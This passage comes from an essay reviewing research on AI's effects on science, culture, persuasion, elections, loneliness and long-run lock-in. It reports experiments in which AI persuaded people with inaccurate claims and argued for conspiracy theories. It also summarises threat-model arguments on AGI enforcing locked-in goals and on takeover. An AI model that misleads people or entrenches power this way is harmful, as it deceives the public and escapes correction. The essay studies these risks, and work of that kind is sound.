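| Social sciences and law | 60% |

Researchers at Asian institutions gained the most, from 43% to 89% depending on the website and the group of authors. This suggests that language models remove a disadvantage unrelated to scientific quality. However, a detector based on wording will miss some users and misclassify some non-users, and researchers may start using a model at a time when they have several papers to finish.

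Good writing also became a less reliable guide to good research. More complex language went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers that seemed to use it. Cover letters on Freelancer.com similarly lost value as a signal. An editor who can't judge a manuscript by its prose has to read the science more closely or rely on the author's reputation and university. Relying on reputation and university would reverse some of the gains made by researchers with weaker English.

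Reviewers have little spare time for closer reading. If half of a field's authors use language models and post 36% more papers each, while the rest post as many as before, the field produces 18% more papers. Reviewers working the same total hours would then have about 15% less time for each paper.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that AI-assisted search led people to newer and more varied literature. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings because the two studies measure different things. A scientist can cite a wider range of earlier work and still choose the same research question as everyone else.

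In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be gradual, ask whether more output could even do harm. The number of papers published each year has grown about 500-fold since 1900, while many measures of scientific progress have stayed flat or fallen, which they call the production–progress paradox. They argue that if writing papers isn't what holds science back, using AI to produce more of them won't speed it up. New ideas need other scientists' attention, and in a crowded field attention tends to stay with work that is already famous.

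Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could improve scientists' predictions without improving their understanding. Astronomers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth could keep improving their forecasts by adding more circles to each planet's path. With modern AI, they might have predicted the planets' positions very accurately and had less reason to look for a better theory. Errors are another risk. The two researchers had earlier found that a common mistake in machine learning, giving a model information about the answers it will be tested on, had affected hundreds of papers in 30 fields.

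The argument is plausible but hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure progress. It also assumes that AI will help more with writing papers than with the slow stages that follow. The proof checker Lean is a partial counterexample in mathematics. It can now check in a day a proof that might have taken experts months, although people still have to understand the result. Biology and medicine have no such checker, so the later stages there are as slow as before.

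### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Biology is also where scientific help from AI could do the most harm. Language models score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has led to fears that they could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of that fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with language models.

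The main measure was how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

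People with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues combined the data after the trial, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

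A modest benefit per task could compound over a long procedure. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The completion figures show no sign of compounding, but four successes against five are too few to rule it out.

The trial is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, because its participants used systems from mid-2025. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of most of the virus protein shells it was tested on. Better models won't necessarily help a beginner who contaminates every dish, because some laboratory skill comes only with practice. But they might help more if they can recognise a mistake in a photograph and explain how to correct it. Users have also become better at asking questions. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have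 appeared by October 2026.

A trial of beginners also can't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist who wanted to cause harm. Such a person already has the manual skills that most of the participants lacked, and may need only the kind of specialist knowledge that a model can supply.

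## Measured effects on culture and public opinion

Most people use AI to write, look things up or talk, and very few use it for research in mathematics or biology. Its effects on culture could therefore reach more people, and sooner, than its effects on science. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that culture is the right place to start. A language model summarises a huge amount of human writing and lets other people reuse it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues compare models with writing and print, which pass information on, and with markets and bureaucracies, which compress it. A price condenses much of what buyers and sellers know into one number, but it can leave out important things, such as the harm from carbon emissions.

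Shalizi (2025), a co-author of Farrell's, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind, which excludes steam power because it changed culture only indirectly. Classifying AI as a cultural technology doesn't establish how large its effects will be or whether they will be good. Farrell and colleagues note that some new cultural technologies have limited effects, while others transformed societies "for good and ill". They also deny that language models are agents, a claim that was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now that Anthropic credits Claude with leading a quarter of its AI research. But a system that acts on its own can still change how culture spreads, so it can be both an agent and a cultural technology.

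Culture changes through variation, transmission and selection, and machines can take part in all three. A model that writes a story adds variation, one that explains an old story to a child transmits it, and an algorithm that ranks stories helps select which ones survive. *Technohybridism* (2026) credits this idea of "machine culture" to a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) found in an experiment that people could learn problem-solving strategies from a machine and keep passing them on to each other, but only if people were unlikely to find the strategies alone, could learn them easily and could see that they were better.

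### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on variation found that AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had had help. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers hardly gained.

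Doshi and Hauser measured how similar stories were using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. Scores for the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these shifts were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

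Each writer had a reason to use AI, but the collection as a whole was less varied. The gain and the loss are measured in different units, a percentage on a rating scale and a change in an angle, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether the net effect is close to zero.

### Writing that drifts towards American norms

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether AI makes people from different cultures write more alike, in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it.

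When only the Indians used AI, their texts moved towards the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with a 0.12 move towards the Indians' unaided style when only the Americans used it. Most Indian participants ignored the model's first suggestion for a festival, which was always Christmas, but AI still changed how they described their own festivals. Unaided essays about Diwali often described worship rituals, while essays written with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. An algorithm could tell an Indian's leave request from an American's 82.9% of the time when the requests were written without AI and 60% of the time when they were written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the AI group.

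This finding is less certain than the statistics suggest. Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs of texts as separate evidence, but the pairs come from only 118 people, and each text appears in dozens of pairs. Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the finding. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), clues to an author's native language have become fainter in research abstracts since language models came into use, although other changes in academic writing could have contributed.

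### What newer studies confirm and correct

The usual measure of similarity between texts, the cosine between their embeddings, can mislead. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that some embeddings mostly reflect how long a text is. If each embedding is a vector of length 1 with a component of size *a* in a direction that all the texts share, and the rest of each vector is unrelated to the others, the cosine between any two is *a*². If longer texts have an *a* of 0.98 instead of 0.95, their similarity rises from 0.90 to 0.96 even though they have nothing more in common. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, the average similarity with one model's embeddings was 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150.

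Liu had earlier reported that conservatives on Reddit began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. In a new analysis, Liu and Shu attribute most of that effect to comment length. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the effect. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, technical answers seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT only because they had grown longer. After adjusting for length, Liu and Shu found no sign that ChatGPT had made writing more alike on either platform.

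Liu and Shu applied the same check to Doshi and Hauser's result, processing the stories again with three other models. They found the effect each time, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations compared with 0.56 originally. The evidence that ideas from AI make writing more similar is therefore fairly good in controlled experiments but weak for whole websites.

How people use AI also matters. For the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some used AI only to explain their own metaphors. Higher numbers in the table mean the metaphors were more alike.

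| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polishes the writer's own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Ideas from AI made metaphors more alike among both native and non-native speakers. They also seemed to remove most of the extra variety that non-native speakers contributed, though a direct test of that change was inconclusive. AI polishing barely changed the range of metaphors but made the explanations sound more alike. When Dong and Yakura prompted three models to imitate the participants, even the best produced only about 75% as much variety as the unaided writers.

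Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar difference between expression and ideas on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Between 2019 and mid-2026, contestants' code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that their approaches had converged. One harmless example is that more contestants now start their random-number generators at 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after they worked with a model that asked questions instead of making suggestions. Developers could therefore avoid much of the narrowing by designing models to ask questions. However, Dong and Yakura's judges rated individual writers higher when AI supplied the ideas, so many users will prefer the design that most reduces variety across the group.

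### Persuasion in both directions

Autocomplete changes people's writing without anyone intending it, but people can also use AI to change minds on purpose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000.

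| Persuader | Average shift in points, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, each AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims instead of 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

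In the fourth experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 several months later, neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave.

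AI can persuade people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. When people were unsure about a theory, a model told to argue for it raised their belief about as much as a model told to argue against it lowered their belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead people.

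AI amplifies what people already intend, so the two effects would cancel out only if people used it equally in both directions. That balance depends on who uses the models and on what developers let them argue. Election campaigns also compete for the same votes, so two campaigns with equally good AI might win no more votes than before. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the company that supplies both campaigns, because it decides which positions its model will defend.

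### Elections

Researchers found little sign that AI fakes changed the results of elections in 2024, although many commentators had feared they would. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral around that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had affected any result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content in the rest cheaply without AI.

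These studies can't rule out small effects, because nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. They are also mostly about images, audio and video, while the strongest laboratory results are about conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for text conversations with voters, and what happened in 2024 is weak evidence about how well that will work.

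AI can have strong effects in the laboratory but no visible effect on elections, because reach matters as much as persuasive power. If AI conversations move people by a lasting 1.9 points but reach only 2% of voters, the average voter moves by about 0.04 points. An advertisement that moves people by 0.1 points and reaches 80% of voters has about twice the effect. But if half of all voters discussed politics with models that leaned the same way, the average would move by almost one point, which could matter in a close election.

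### Chatbots as company

In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published an experiment in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Their revised analysis found that neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

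People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Because participants decided how long to talk, random assignment can't establish whether heavier use caused these outcomes. Heavy use might make people lonelier, but lonely people might also talk to chatbots more, and a break-up during the month could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

All the participants used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been lonelier without one. The null results don't prove the effects were zero either. A comparison of text with one of the voices had about 330 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation but not a much smaller one. Opposite effects could also cancel out in the averages, for example if a chatbot comforts a housebound widower but keeps a shy student from making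 friends.

### Why culture is hard to score

Even a perfect measure of cultural sameness wouldn't show whether sameness is a loss. Farrell and colleagues recall an older disagreement about this. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform and deadening, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of life and soften conflict. An Indian applying for a job in Chicago may want AI to make their letter sound American, even if a reader of Indian essays would regret losing what the AI left out.

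In Liu and Shu's Reddit data, comments by left-wing and right-wing users of the same forums became harder to tell apart between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. In the forum for questions to conservatives, an algorithm's score at distinguishing the two groups fell from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Many people might welcome this convergence as a sign of calmer debate, while others might think people were giving up on real disagreements.

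A technology can also change the values people later use to judge it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, but few people who grew up with books consider that a serious loss.

Suppose AI makes writing faster, which counts as +4, and less distinctive, which counts as −2. People who care three times as much about distinctiveness as about speed would score the change at 1 × 4 + 3 × (−2) = −2. If years of using AI led them to care three times as much about speed as about distinctiveness, they would score the same change at 3 × 4 + 1 × (−2) = +10.

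Neither the values people held before a technology changed them nor the ones they held afterward are obviously the right ones to judge it by. Judging by the earlier values treats every later change of mind as a mistake, while judging by the later ones approves of any technology that people come to like because it changed their values. A cautious rule would call a change good only if it were good by both sets of values, which leaves this example undecided. How the values changed also matters. People who know both kinds of writing and come to prefer the faster one may have learned something, but people who know only the faster one have had no chance to compare. Independent comparison may be harder with AI than it was with print, because a chatbot can argue for its own merits to the people judging it.

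## Whether the effects fade or last

Most of the opinion change that AI produced in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wore off. Other changes last for centuries. Hundreds of millions of people in Latin America still speak Spanish because of conquests that began in the 1490s. If AI's benefits and harms last for different lengths of time, that difference alone could decide whether the net effect is good, bad or neutral.

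### Adding up an effect that shrinks

Suppose AI makes society better off by an amount *d* in the first year, and the difference then shrinks by a fraction *r* each year. The total effect is:

*d* + *d*(1 − *r*) + *d*(1 − *r*)² + … = *d*/*r*

| Shrinks each year by | Total effect | Time to halve | Share that arrives in the first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*d* | 3 years | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 20*d* | 14 years | 92% |
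| 1% | 100*d* | 69 years | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1,000*d* | 693 years | 5% |

If benefits and harms shrink at the same rate, how long they last affects the size of the net effect but not its sign. If the rates differ, duration can change the sign too. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 100 units in the first year that shrinks by 5% a year, and a harm of 3 units that shrinks by 0.1% a year. The benefit eventually adds up to 2,000 units and the harm to 3,000, so the net effect is −1,000. Yet the benefit exceeds the harm in each of the first 70 years or so, and the running total stays positive for about 1,100 years. If the harm had started at 2 units, the two totals would have been equal, and AI would have been neutral in the long run even though the people who saw it arrive would have seen far more benefit than harm.

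The sum counts a unit of welfare in the year 3000 as equal to a unit now. Someone who gives each year's welfare 3% less weight than the year before would count the benefit as about 1,270 units and the harm of 3 units a year as about 97. Many economists discount the future this way, but many philosophers think it is wrong to care less about people only because they live later. Two people could therefore agree on every effect AI will have and still disagree about whether it was good on balance.

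### Why most effects seem to wash out

Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how it might affect the very long-run future. A common objection is that the effects of almost anything people do will "wash out", so that *r* is rarely anywhere near as low as 0.1%.

The history of invention offers some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time without either man. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Likewise, if an AI company has close rivals, the world would probably get similar systems at about the same time without it.

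Predictions also get worse the further ahead they look. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead, though it stayed somewhat above it. Tarsney, a philosopher, knew of no collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead, so there is no data on how accurate such forecasts are.

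These two kinds of evidence concern whether effects last and whether people can predict them. If Bell had not invented the telephone, Gray's would have made up for most of the difference. But failing to predict an action's effects does not make them fade, because an action can change the world permanently in ways that nobody could have predicted.

The details of an invention can have lasting effects even if the invention itself was bound to come. More than half of the world's railway track has the gauge that George Stephenson used for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that a breakthrough could also have very long-lasting effects merely by coming sooner, if it arrives in time to avert a large threat such as a global pandemic. And people can destroy things that nobody later brings back. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025),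 an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, cites the crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

### Events that undo an early difference

Tarsney turned the objection into a model. Suppose an action puts the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in. The difference lasts until the first "nullifying event", after which the action no longer matters. A negative event destroys the good state, as when a war wipes out a civilisation that an earlier project had saved from disease. A positive event brings the good state about without the action, as Gray would have done for the telephone. If such events happen at a constant rate *r*, the expected difference shrinks by that fraction each year, and the total is again about *d*/*r*.

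In his main example, a donor has $1 million. Giving it as cash to very poor people would add about 3,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic research might instead help humanity survive the next 1,000 years, and Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it would raise the chance of survival by only 2 in 100 trillion. If people stay on Earth and continue to have 6 billion healthy years of life annually, then *d* is 6 billion × 2/100 trillion = 0.00012 healthy years. The research does more good than the cash only if 0.00012/*r* is more than 3,000, so *r* must be below 0.00000004, or less than one nullifying event every 25 million years.

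Less pessimistic assumptions change the answer greatly. If the money raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the future held 100 times as much welfare each year, *d* would be 60 and the research would do more good than the health programmes at any *r* below 0.02 (2% a year). If people settled other stars, the resources available to them would grow roughly with the cube of time. The threshold would then be about 0.00018 even with the original odds of success, and a tenfold fall in *r* could raise the expected total about 10,000-fold. Thornley's *Summary* of a later version gives lower thresholds, 0.000000012 if people stay on Earth and 0.000135 if they settle other stars, because it compares the research with health programmes that bring 10,000 healthy years instead of 3,000.

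Since nobody knows *r*, Tarsney also considers assigning probabilities to several values. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI's effects shrink by 5% a year and a 1% chance that they shrink by 0.001% a year. The expected total is 0.99 × 20*d* + 0.01 × 100,000*d*, or about 1,020*d*, and 98% of it comes from the unlikely case. Someone could therefore be almost sure that AI's effects will fade, even though its expected effect depends almost entirely on the case where they last. Tarsney thinks longtermism survives his challenge for anyone willing to reason this way, but he is uneasy because the conclusion can depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

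He adds that *r* is probably higher for changes in institutions and values than for extinction, since people can reverse such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. Most of the social effects people expect from AI are of this kind, so under the model they are more likely to fade, unless AI itself makes institutions harder to change.

A difference can also last without mattering, a possibility Tarsney calls "neutral attractors". A civilisation might be very hard to destroy but drift unpredictably between good and bad periods, so that its expected value is close to zero. Saving it would then change the far future permanently without making it much better or worse in expectation. On a smaller scale, the choice of railway gauge has lasted but hardly matters.

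### How AI could preserve goals

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They count a feature of the world as locked in once people can rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. A society can therefore be locked in while it keeps changing, if it can no longer leave a narrow range of paths.

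MacAskill's essay retells their argument with the example of a single dominant power that wants a constitution to last for ever. It would have to:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
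3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the systems now in charge still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

The copies protect the goals because digital errors are easy to repair. Suppose each of three copies has a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage in any year, and a repair system uses the other two to restore whatever one copy loses. Two copies would fail in the same year about three times in a million years. With five copies, three would fail together about once in 100 million years. Human institutions have had nothing like this, because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently.

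The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A person who took over the repair system could alter all of them at once. The copies also don't protect the institution from enemies. Finnveden and his co-authors base their claim that it could last millions of years on the assumption that most of the world's economic and military power backs it from the start.

MacAskill expects other causes of change to weaken too. Rulers who never died would not need successors. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, so a dictator could fill a country with people who sincerely approved of him. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. And if star systems proved much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claimed them first might be able to keep them.

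None of this has to exist when the process starts. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take it past 10,000 years, but only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. To last indefinitely, it therefore has to make each stage safer than the one before, as well as longer.

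### How well lock-in would hold

No regime or creed has stayed the same for even 5,000 years, which is evidence against lasting effects. MacAskill answers that past turmoil doesn't show that turmoil will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but still ends up in one slot. The analogy illustrates his point, but people know that roulette balls stop and have never seen a civilisation stop changing, so it doesn't settle whether one will.

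Another difficulty is that the first step requires developers to give an AGI exactly the goals they want, which Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't do. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI could still lock in a future, but one that nobody chose. The objection is therefore a better argument against a stable utopia or dictatorship than for the view that AI's effects will fade.

The problem of interpretation is harder to dismiss. If James Madison came back today, he would know what he meant by "the press", but he would have to learn about the modern world to decide whether it covers a chatbot, and what he learned might change his mind about other things too. A reloaded AGI has the same problem. The more it learns, the more useful its rulings on new cases become, but the less reliable it is as a record of the original goals. An institution might at least reduce the number of new cases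 by banning anything its founders could not have understood.

MacAskill's own estimate is less dramatic than his examples. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. If the standard deviation of those outcomes is 100 today, it would fall to about 82. So even someone who takes lock-in very seriously can expect most of today's uncertainty to remain in 2100. He also assumed that AGI was likely to come soon, citing Metaculus forecasters who in 2025 gave it a 77% chance by 2045. People who expect AI to spread slowly would expect a smaller reduction.

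### A future that survives and falls short

MacAskill doubts the common longtermist view that extinction is the one event whose effects are sure to last. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth. He gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. That leaves about a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the region would stay empty. Preventing extinction would mostly determine who lives here, so its value depends on whether people would do better than their replacements.

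*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays, separates the future's value into the chance that civilisation survives and how well people do if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is worth 10 points, where the best possible future is worth 100. Removing all risk of extinction would add 2 points (20% × 10), while making every surviving future ideal would add 72 (80% × 90).

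The result depends on the 10%, and one would expect a figure that low if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, which may be the case. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching such a future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to get there if the island is large, close and easy to see, or if the crew can navigate and are heading for it. A single mistake could be enough to keep society from reaching one of the best futures. Suppose a future's value is the product of five things, such as how free people are and how they treat any conscious machines. If society gets each of them 70% right, it achieves only 17% of the best possible value (0.7⁵). If the five are added instead, it achieves 70%. We can't find out whether separate goods multiply or add up by making better forecasts, because that is a question about value.

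A future can also fall short of the best without being bad. A world worth 10% of the ideal might be far better than the present one, and someone who asks whether AI improved matters would compare that world with one without AI. MacAskill's argument shows how much people could lose by settling for a mediocre future, but it gives no reason to expect AI to make things worse.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, are less hopeful about what people would preserve. They accept that values could lock in, but think concern for the distant future is unlikely to be among them while people favour themselves and those close to them. If the first group to control advanced AI has ordinary motives, the lasting effect may be its own advantage.

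### Whether ploughs still shape attitudes to women

The best evidence that a technology can affect values for many centuries comes from "persistence studies", in which economists link features of modern places to events in the distant past. In 2013 Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn published one that tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea about the plough. She argued that because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, men in ploughing societies did more of the farming while women worked at home, and people came to see that division as natural.

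Alesina and his colleagues combined records of how pre-industrial peoples farmed with modern data on their descendants. Where more people's ancestors had used the plough, fewer women had paid jobs, owned firms or sat in parliament, and people had less equal views of men and women. Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the researchers also used climate and soil to predict where it was adopted. Climate and soil largely determined which crops people grew, and wheat and barley benefit from ploughing more than sorghum and millet do. The result held in this test and among the children of immigrants, who had grown up under the same laws and in the same labour market but whose parents came from different places.

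If the finding is right, the plough changed people's values, and the change lasted even after tractors removed the need for a strong driver. Early ploughmen could not have foreseen or intended this.

The economist Morgan Kelly has challenged the statistics behind much of this research. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a study covers 100 countries in 10 regions, and countries in the same region are almost identical. The study has only about 10 independent observations, so its margin of error should be about three times (√10) as wide as if all 100 were independent. An effect that seemed to be four standard errors from zero, too large to put down to chance, is then only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, a result that often occurs by chance.

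Kelly re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals, replacing their historical variables with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, as climate does. In most cases the random numbers explained the modern data at least as well as the real history had. The past may still have lasting effects, but such correlations are much weaker evidence of them than they appear. The comparison of immigrants' children is less vulnerable to this problem because it holds their surroundings fixed, though their parents' home countries may still resemble neighbouring ones. Published studies are also a selected group, since economists seldom write papers about ancient practices that left no trace.

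### Consequences that nobody can foresee

An effect can also last without anyone being able to predict it. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who has children, or when, changes who is born in every later generation. Lenman concluded that people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so anyone who judges acts by their total consequences has little idea which acts are right.

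One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but killing her might too, perhaps because a different child would then be born in another village. If every possible effect is matched by an equally likely opposite one, the unknown effects add nothing to the expected value, and the bandit should act on the effects he can foresee. Lenman rejected this reply, doubting that ignorance alone justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely.

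In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for cases like the bandit's, whose kind of ignorance she called simple, but argued that the reply fails in "complex" cases. In those, people have real reasons to think that an action's indirect effects will tend to be good, other real reasons to think they will tend to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a donation to prevent deaths from malaria. It probably changes the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both for and against the view that a larger population would be good.

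AI is a complex case because there are systematic reasons to expect both good long-run effects, from faster medical research, and bad ones, from easier dictatorship, and these reasons are not symmetrical. Even general arguments about accidents support opposite conclusions. MacAskill is optimistic partly because people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for that reason. Persson and Savulescu reply that harming is easier than helping, so accidental effects and side effects will tend to be harmful.

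Suppose the good route would be worth +1,000 and the bad one −1,000, and exactly one of them will happen. If the evidence allows any probability between 40% and 60% for the good route, the expected value could be anything from −200 to +200, and zero's position in the middle of that range is no reason to choose it. Tarsney avoids this problem in his model by assuming that people can put a precise probability on everything, though he grants that many people doubt this. Even with precise probabilities, the expected value would be exactly zero only by coincidence.

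A small bonus helps to tell the two kinds of ignorance apart. If the bandit has no reason to favour either choice, offering him one coin to spare the woman should decide it. But if a government can't decide whether faster AI development would be good for the next thousand years, an extra $1 million in tax revenue should not settle the question, because its doubts are far larger than the bonus.

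## What researchers and the public expect

Surveys have asked thousands of researchers and members of the public what long-run effect they expect AI to have. The results depend heavily on which answers respondents can choose. Someone who expects a neutral effect can't say so if the only choices are good and bad, and the neutral answers that some pollsters offer don't all mean the same thing.

### A fifth of the probability

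The most useful survey on this question comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the answers of 2,704 researchers.

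| Long-run effect | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
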